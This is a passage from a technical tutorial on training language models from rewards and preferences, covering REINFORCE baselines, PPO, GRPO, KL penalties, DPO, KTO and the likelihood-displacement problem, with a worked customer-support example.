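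$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

The model has far too many possible replies to compute this sum. But the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over replies sampled from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

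Training can sample replies, score them, and change each reply's log-probability in proportion to its reward. The update uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a person or a program as well as a network.

SFT uses the same formula, except that the replies come from a fixed dataset instead of the current model and every weight is 1. Filtered SFT gives the replies it keeps a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Neither method uses negative weights, which lower a reply's probability.

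For a single choice between replies, the gradient on each logit is the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, π(*a*)(*r*(*a*) − *J*). A step of size 1 gives:

| Reply | Before | Reward | Change in logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for name and email | 0.30 | +1 | +0.42 | 0.47 |
| B: asks for account number again | 0.60 | −1 | −0.36 | 0.43 |
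| C: irrelevant | 0.10 | −1 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

These changes are exactly 0.6 times those from one demonstration of A, which were +0.70, −0.60 and −0.10. When one reply is good and all the others are equally bad, the average policy gradient update points in the same direction as the SFT update on the good reply. Here, it equals the SFT update multiplied by twice that reply's probability. The update is therefore tiny when the model rarely gives the good reply, which is a good reason to run SFT first.

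The policy gradient and SFT have different update directions when there are several good replies or when some bad replies are worse than others. If A is split into two wordings with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the policy gradient raises their logits by 0.28 and 0.14, whereas SFT on one wording lowers the other's logit. If the irrelevant reply C scores 0 instead of −1, its score is above the average of −0.3, so the policy gradient raises its logit by 0.03 and lowers B's by 0.42.

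With a yes-or-no reward, scoring good replies 1 and bad ones 0 halves every change in the table, even though the bad samples then have no weight. With enough fresh samples, a single step of filtered SFT therefore moves the model in the same direction as a step that also penalizes bad replies. Real training uses small batches and often reuses them, so the two methods can still behave differently.

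### Baselines and critics

A small batch can give a misleading update. If the model samples only C, the reward of −1 lowers C's logit by 0.90 and raises A's by 0.30 and B's by 0.60. The bad reply B gains most because it was more probable than A. The updates average out to the changes in the table only over many samples.

Reward models have no fixed zero point, which makes this worse. A reward model trained on comparisons could just as well have scored the replies 11, 9 and 9. Sampling C would then raise its logit by 8.1, although C is a bad reply. To prevent this, training subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average reward for the prompt, which is 9.6 here. The result, called the advantage, is +1.4 for A and −0.6 for B and C, and it stays the same if a constant is added to every score. Sampling C now lowers its logit by 0.54.

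Subtracting a baseline *b* doesn't change the average gradient, as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, shows in one line. The probabilities always sum to 1, and the derivative of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof requires that *b* not depend on the sampled reply. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) meets this condition by sampling several replies to each prompt and comparing each reply's reward with the average reward of the others.

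PPO instead trains a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose good replies earn 1 and bad ones 0, and the model writes "Could you give me your account number?" The critic might predict 0.30 up to the word "your" and 0.02 after "account". The drop shows where the reply went wrong. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) uses these predictions to give each token its own advantage:

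$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With λ = 0, "account" gets −0.28 and the words before it get 0. This is precise, but only if the critic is right. With λ = 1, every word up to and including "account" gets −0.30, which relies less on the critic but is less precise about which word was at fault. Values in between can cause problems in long replies. At λ = 0.95, a reward 200 tokens later is weighted by only about 0.00004, so the updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists this decay among the known problems of PPO for language models. Another is that developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which biases its early predictions.

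An untrained critic can be much worse than no critic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in rewards their critic explained while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The critic scored −32 at the start and about 0.55 after 800 steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average reward. Even after those 800 steps, its predictions early in a reply mostly reflected how hard the problem was. When it compared the openings of a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, it did little better than chance at identifying the right one. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked the right one higher 84% of the time.

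### Limiting each update

Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of replies. After the first step, the model that wrote the replies is no longer quite the model in training. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled, and clips that ratio:

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

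A common choice for ε is 0.2. If we again treat each reply as one token, the update from A stops raising A's probability once it passes 0.36, which is 1.2 times 0.30. The update from B stops lowering B's probability once it falls below 0.48, which is 0.8 times 0.60. If other updates have moved a probability the wrong way, the `min` leaves the correction in place, however far the probability has moved.

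Clipping removes the gradient only after a probability has passed the limit, so a single step can overshoot it, as the step in the table did when it took A from 0.30 to 0.47. Clipping also limits how much rare tokens can gain, because a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. DAPO, a later variant, therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28.

### Comparing replies within a group

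Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of replies to one prompt and calculates each advantage from the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For one success and three failures, scored 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Scores of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages.

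When every reply in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the support model gives reply A 30% of the time, this happens in about a quarter of groups of four. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which trains a research agent with groups of five, leaves such groups out of training. It also removes a task from the pool once all five attempts succeed, or once all five fail three times in a row.

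Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare outcomes. One success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of +3.87. This may help with difficult prompts, where a rare success is informative, but it also amplifies a rare failure on an easy prompt, even if a scoring error caused it. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages then equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

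GRPO also gives every token in a reply the same advantage. If the model writes "I'm sorry about that. Could you give me your account number?", the apology gets the same −0.58 as the mistake. The standard version divides each reply's loss by its length, so a bad reply of 200 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a bad reply of 20 tokens gets. This can favour long bad replies over short ones.

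### Staying near the starting model

Clipping compares the policy with its version from a few steps earlier, so many small updates can still carry it a long way. When the reward comes from a reward model, this invites over-optimization, such as the repeated goodbyes from Meta's chatbot. Developers can prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before reward-guided training, the reference model, and subtracting a KL penalty from the reward:

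$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In practice, training compares the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each sampled token. PPO usually subtracts the difference, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the token's reward, while GRPO adds a KL term weighted by β to the loss. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

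This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model's replies:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*.

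For the support chat, β = 5 gives A a probability of 0.39, β = 1 gives it 0.76 and β = 0.5 gives it 0.96. B and C have equal rewards, so B stays six times as probable as C. Without the penalty, the best policy would give A every time. ILQL with η = 1 produced the same result as β = 1, because both multiply the original probabilities by an exponential of the reward. ILQL applies this factor while writing, whereas PPO and GRPO gradually train it into the model.

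Nobody can compute *Z* for a real model, because it sums over every possible reply. The formula is still useful because it gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, which is the starting point of direct preference optimization (DPO). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) instead anchors the penalty to the model that generated the samples and fits the formula by least squares. This avoids both clipping and groups of replies.

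### Costs and current practice

Training a model with Adam, the usual training algorithm, and mostly 16-bit arithmetic takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because training also stores gradients and running averages of them. A frozen model, which is only run, needs about 2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT needs about 128 GB. PPO with a critic, a reference model and a reward model of the same size needs about 288 GB, and GRPO, which has no critic, needs about 160 GB. These totals exclude working memory and the sampling software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, similarly puts the saving from dropping the critic at close to half the run's memory.

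| Method | Effect of bad replies | Networks in training | Sampling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | None | 1 trained | Once, in advance | Few examples from hard prompts |
| Return conditioning | Train the low-score label | 1 trained | Once, in advance | Needs complete good replies in the data |
| ILQL | Lower the value of their tokens | 2 trained, 1 slow copy | None if scored replies exist | Two networks in use |
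| PPO | Lower their probability | 2 trained, up to 2 frozen | Throughout training | Unreliable critic, especially early |
| GRPO | Lower their probability | 1 trained, up to 2 frozen | Throughout, several replies per prompt | No learning from tied groups |

PPO also takes longer because it trains a critic alongside the policy. GRPO has no critic, but it needs several replies to every prompt, and generating them takes a lot of compute when they are long.

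Many published training runs in 2026 use a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaving it out as the norm in recent large open systems. Sometimes the reason is practical: *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, omits the reference model that the penalty requires because it didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs. Systems trained without the penalty mostly use verifiable rewards, such as checking a mathematical answer, which leave the policy less to exploit. Lambert still considers the penalty critical when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, as it usually does in chat.

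Developers also increasingly sample and train at the same time on separate GPUs so that training doesn't wait for the longest reply, which means the samples come from a slightly outdated model. Even with identical parameters, the sampling and training software can compute slightly different probabilities. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this mismatch adds a drift to the gradient that is unrelated to which replies were good, and proposes subtracting it. A more established correction weights each token by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability, often capped at 2.

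Critics are being used again for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model's attempts at a task had become so long that the system split them into pieces, and the number of pieces varied too much for simple group comparisons.

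Developers are also finding ways to make critics more reliable. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, trains the critic for one full pass over a dataset before the policy is first updated. Li and colleagues blame much of PPO's instability on the policy updates. When they made between 2 and 16 updates per batch, the model either settled on a narrow set of tokens or became steadily more random. Making only one update per batch kept training stable for hundreds of steps, and clipping has almost no effect in that case.

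*Li²SAO* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that uses a critic and a single reply per prompt. GRPO did better on reasoning problems answered in one turn, and the critic did better on tool-using tasks with many turns. Li²SAO starts training with group comparisons and switches to the critic once the critic has learned enough. A critic probably helps less with short chat replies, since they are closer to the single-turn case. But the single-turn comparison used reasoning problems, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposed the single-reply method, says its results may not carry over to training on human feedback.

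## Learning from good and bad replies without a reward model

PPO and GRPO need new replies throughout training and something to score them. A developer may instead have a fixed set of replies that people marked good or bad, or pairs of replies in which a rater picked the better one. Several methods train directly on such data, almost as simply as SFT. The first came from dialogue research, where developers wanted chatbots to stop repeating themselves, contradicting themselves and answering insults with insults.

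### Early methods for dialogue

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, started from the problem of repetition. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the phrases in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept the SFT loss for the human text and added a second loss for each unwanted token *c*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid s)\big)$$

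This loss is zero when the token has probability 0 and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. It needed no human labels, because the unwanted tokens came from the words already in the text. A second version let the model write a continuation and penalized the phrases it repeated. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the method to dialogue, including replies that people had labelled as contradictions.

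Unlikelihood training lowers the bad token's logit by the step size times the token's probability, and it raises all other logits in proportion to their probabilities. In the support chat, one step of size 1 against reply B, which asks for the account number again, lowers B's logit by 0.60. It raises the logit of the good reply A by 0.45 and that of the irrelevant reply C by 0.15. C's logit rises because the loss contains no information about which alternative is better. These changes shrink as the bad reply becomes less likely. If B had a probability of 0.01, its logit would fall by only 0.01.

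Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave the network a second output layer, or head. The first head predicts the next token as usual and learns from ordinary text. The second gives, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the reply counts as good if that token comes next. It learns from labelled good and bad replies. To write a reply, the system multiplies the two:

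$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\; P(\text{good} \mid s, a)^{\gamma}$$

A bad token therefore keeps its probability in the first head, and the second head suppresses it when the model writes a reply. Developers can change γ after training, and setting it to 0 switches the second head off. The method is fast because both heads share one network. On a test with toxic prompts, it took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the plain model. Two earlier methods that ran a separate classifier took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds. Human raters judged 107 of its 150 replies safe, compared with 54 for the plain model.

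Each label trains only one of the second head's outputs, the one for the token that appeared, so Arora and colleagues added a loss that keeps the other outputs near 0.5. This raised the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 93.3%. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) later trained DIRECTOR on good and bad labels that people gave while chatting, and found that this worked better than using the same labels to rerank finished replies.

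Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, went back to changing the token probabilities themselves. A label on a bad token doesn't name a better one, so their method draws a replacement from the model's own most probable tokens. It then trains the model to score the replacement above the bad token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,z(\text{bad}) - z(\text{replacement})}\big)$$

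This is the Bradley-Terry loss from reward modelling, applied to two logits. The bad token's logit falls, the replacement token's logit rises by the same amount, and no other logit changes. The method depends on a model that can already suggest sensible replacements, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. In the support chat, the method would draw A as the replacement three times out of four and C once.

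The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 against B under each method. The DIRECTOR results are based on assumed second-head outputs of 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C, with γ = 1.

| Reply | Before | Unlikelihood | DIRECTOR, while writing | CRINGE, if it draws A | CRINGE, if it draws C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for name and email | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| B: asks for account number again | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
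| C: irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Adolphs and colleagues compared the methods on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. The untreated model gave safe replies to 59.4% of toxic prompts. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, CRINGE to 94.5% and DIRECTOR to 95.2%. The model's replies in ordinary conversation overlapped with human ones about as much as before, so it had not become safe by giving the same bland answer to everything. On a test of contradictions, the untreated model scored 79.3%, compared with 92.3% after unlikelihood training, 95.3% with CRINGE and 94.7% with DIRECTOR.

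In a second round of CRINGE, a classifier labelled the model's own replies and the model trained on those as well, reaching 99.9% on the safety test. The same classifier scored the test, so part of that gain may come from the model learning what this classifier accepts. CRINGE still did better in a check with a different safety tool.

### From preference pairs to a loss

CRINGE has to guess a better alternative, but a preference pair contains one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on such pairs. Its starting point is the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the sum *Z*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

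$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. *Z* is the same for both, so it cancels, and training never has to compute it. The probability that a rater picks the chosen reply $y_w$ over the rejected reply $y_l$ then depends only on the two policies. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of π\* and minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

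$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r$, a reply's implicit reward, is β times its log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Since the reward is computed from these probabilities, training needs no separate reward model, and it needs no sampling either. By the memory figures given earlier, training an 8-billion-parameter model with a reference model loaded takes about 144 GB, half of what PPO needs. Because the pairs are fixed, developers can compute the reference probabilities in advance and then unload the reference model.

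The gradient shows what happens to the two replies:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets raises the chosen reply's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The σ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 because the policy still equals the reference model and both implicit rewards are zero. The weight is 0.27 when the chosen reply's implicit reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's and 0.05 when it is 3 higher, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. When it is 3 lower, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

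For a pair with A chosen and B rejected, and β = 1, the first step raises A's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. C's logit doesn't change, because raising A pushes it down exactly as much as lowering B pushes it up. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10.

β determines how far training shifts the model's probabilities before it settles. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, the ratio of A's probability to B's is then about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous vote. The loss then keeps falling as the preferred reply's lead grows, so training keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly.

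Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO to use pairs in which both replies come from the reference model. Developers who use a public dataset written by other models can first run SFT on its chosen replies to bring the reference model closer to the data. Zhao and colleagues classify this kind of DPO as off-policy learning that mostly reshapes behaviour the model can already produce. Online versions are closer to RL because they repeatedly sample new pairs from the current model and have them judged.

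### Learning from single labels

A thumbs-down on one reply doesn't come with a better reply to the same message. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for such labels. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Writing *r* for a reply's log-ratio, without β, the losses for a good and a bad reply are

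$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big]$$

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model, in KL divergence. Sampling replies to measure this would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. If training makes polite phrases more probable everywhere, the mismatched replies also become more probable, $z_0$ rises, and a good reply gets less credit for its politeness, so to make progress training has to raise the probability of what distinguishes the good reply.

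Like DPO, KTO gives little weight to replies that the model already handles well, but it also gives little weight to replies that the model gets badly wrong. Its weight on a reply is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when the reply is at the reference point and falls to about 0.05 at a scaled distance of 3 on either side. DPO's weight on a pair that is wrong by 3 is 0.95. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's low weight on badly wrong replies as an advantage, because a label that strongly contradicts the model may be a mistake. They also note that KTO may ignore difficult examples the model needs.

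The two λ weights let developers set the strength of good and bad replies separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good replies 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good reply for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be 10 to 15. To test this, they discarded 90% of the good replies in a dataset. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the rest with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, where avoiding the worst replies matters more, they suggest increasing the relative weight of bad replies.

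KTO did surprisingly well even on data collected as pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on pairs split into separate good and bad replies scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, against 40.0% with DPO. The evidence for chat is weaker. In a test with only one reply per prompt, which left KTO with 72% less data, GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's replies to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the test shows that KTO performed about as well as DPO with less data, but doesn't show that it was better.

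Ethayarajh and colleagues also point to cases where raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reference model gives A probability 0.30 and B 0.60, and β is 1. The best DPO policy multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 1.5, from 0.5 to 0.75, so the model still gives B, the less popular reply, more often. A KTO update raises A relative to B. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, which also moves the model towards A and stops only because of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 the ratio is multiplied by about 58 instead, and the model gives A much more often than B.

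Google DeepMind's *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a method that also doesn't need pairs, but it treats RL as probabilistic inference. Earlier methods of this kind could learn only from successes. This one can also learn from failures, and it works with several replies per prompt or with only one kind of feedback. KTO remains in use, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

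### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two replies' log-ratios, so it can fall while both replies become less probable. For example, if β = 0.1 and the log-ratios have reached −5 for the chosen reply and −15 for the rejected one, the gap is 10, the implicit lead is 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313. The chosen reply is now about 150 times less likely than before training and the rejected one about 3 million times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to replies that nobody judged.

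This can't happen in the support chat as described so far, because there each reply has its own logit. A real network computes all its logits from the same internal state. A tiny network, for example, could sum up the conversation in a single number *h*, and compute each token's logit by multiplying *h* by a number belonging to that token and adding a constant. Suppose that number is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the network with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" then raises *h*, because this widens the gap between their logits. Raising *h* by 1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. If "No" started with a probability of 0.85, "Never" with 0.05 and "Yes" with 0.10, then "No" falls to 0.53 and "Never" to 0.01, while "Yes" rises to 0.46.

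Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this in real models and called it likelihood displacement. They gave each model a statement and asked it to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen reply and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

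| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other three, the probability went partly to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier explanations for this effect were limited model capacity, long replies or large numbers of examples. None of these can fully explain the effect if it appears with one prompt and one token. Razin and colleagues attribute it to geometry like that of the tiny network. Each token has a vector, and subtracting the rejected token's vector from the chosen token's gives a direction. The tokens that gain the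 most probability are those whose vectors point in that direction. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the result may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

For longer replies, the network's internal states matter too. Add up the states at every position of the chosen reply to get a vector $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected reply to get $H_l$. The team's similarity score, CHES, is

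$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen replies. The team tested this by training separately on groups of 512 pairs from two public preference datasets, with the groups ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, chosen replies lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of words two replies share did not predict the effect, so a developer can't find the troublesome pairs just by reading them.

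The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts more often made them refuse less. The team sampled two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an AI judge identify the refusals, and marked refusals as better than compliance. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. In those pairs, training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a similar one, and some of the probability went to harmful answers.

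These models are small, and the dataset is narrow, with many near-identical pairs because of how it was built. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, which suggests that the displacement is often harmless there.

### Where the probability goes

A second cause is how rare the rejected reply is. Suppose the support model gives the bad reply B a probability of only 0.01, the good reply A 0.30 and the irrelevant reply C 0.69. One step of size 1 on only the half of DPO that lowers log π(B) reduces B's logit by one minus its probability, or 0.99. It raises the other logits by their own probabilities, 0.30 for A and 0.69 for C.

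| Reply | Before | Change in logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for name and email | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.23 |
| B: asks for account number again | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| C: irrelevant | 0.69 | +0.69 | 0.77 |

B had almost no probability to lose, yet the step moved a lot of probability among the replies. C gained the most because it was already the most probable, and most of its gain came from A. Unlikelihood training would have lowered B's logit by 0.01 and left the other two almost unchanged, because its loss pushes a bad reply down in proportion to the reply's probability. Lowering a log-probability instead pushes hardest on replies that the model hardly ever gives. DPO's weight doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how much a reply's probability has changed from the reference model's, not on how probable the reply is. A rejected reply starts with a weight of 0.5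 whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.01.

If the push towards A acted on the same three logits with the same strength, it would more than offset the loss, and A would rise to 0.54. But in real replies the two pushes mostly act at different places. For example, "Could you give me your name?" and "Could you give me your account number?" share their first five words and then differ. After that point, nothing offsets the push against the rejected words.

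*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect, because pushing down an unlikely output squeezes probability into the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, first with SFT and then with DPO. Throughout training, they measured the probability of many kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected replies, paraphrases of each, and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the probabilities of all these replies fell. The chosen replies fell more slowly than their paraphrases, and the rejected ones faster than theirs, so the training signal was having its intended effect despite the general decline.

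To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen replies. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had produced a smaller rise for the chosen replies themselves, from −130 to −90. The model was giving more probability to the tokens it already ranked first, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why heavily trained models sometimes repeat phrases. The effect was worse when SFT lasted longer before DPO, which fits the arithmetic, since SFT concentrates probability on fewer replies.

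### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen reply to the DPO loss. In the example with log-ratios of −5 and −15, the DPO loss fell by 0.38. An SFT term with a weight of 0.1 would add 0.5 for the fall in the chosen reply's log-probability, so the total loss would rise instead of falling. DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, similarly adds a penalty when the chosen reply becomes less probable than under the reference model.

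Razin and colleagues compared the SFT term with filtering on their refusal data. The term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals more than the term did, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. This is a good reason to remove pairs that are too alike, at least when a dataset has many of them. But filtering this way discards at least 85% of the data, which is wasteful if people had to judge every pair.

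Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected replies as well as the chosen ones before running DPO. The rejected replies are then no longer so unlikely when DPO pushes against them, so the squeezing is weaker. Before DPO, the model with this extra training was slightly worse than the ordinary model, with ChatGPT preferring its replies in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its replies in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. Two passes later, these figures had fallen to 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the judge and on when training stops.

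Sampling the pairs from the current model should help for the same reason, since a model's own replies are seldom very improbable. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one explanation of why on-policy DPO tends to beat off-policy DPO. But the pairs that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often were also on-policy. A model's own replies are more likely to resemble each other, so sampling from the current model reduces one cause of the problem and may worsen the other. It can also produce few or no examples of the failure that training is meant to penalize. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) reports that penalizing a failure its counselling models rarely produced had no effect.

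Later work has mostly tried to control how training lowers the probability of rejected replies. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies that the model already handles correctly but that still produce a large, noisy gradient. It concludes that the problem is the failure to regulate this gradient, not preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that negative updates grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. To discourage steps in those directions, it uses an existing technique that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability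 of bad replies, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

Researchers still disagree about whether the chosen reply must lose probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that it must, though the paper's own remedy is to lower the rejected reply's probability less strongly. If SFT has made the reference model match the distribution of chosen replies, their average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers the log-probability of the chosen replies on average. The argument is sound under that condition, but a reference model never matches a finite dataset exactly, and the chosen replies in Razin and colleagues' least similar pairs gained probability. Still, the argument shows that a small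 fall in the chosen reply's probability is not alarming by itself. The refusal experiment suggests that a more useful check is to sample from the model during training and read what it now produces in place of the chosen replies.

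## What the bad replies add

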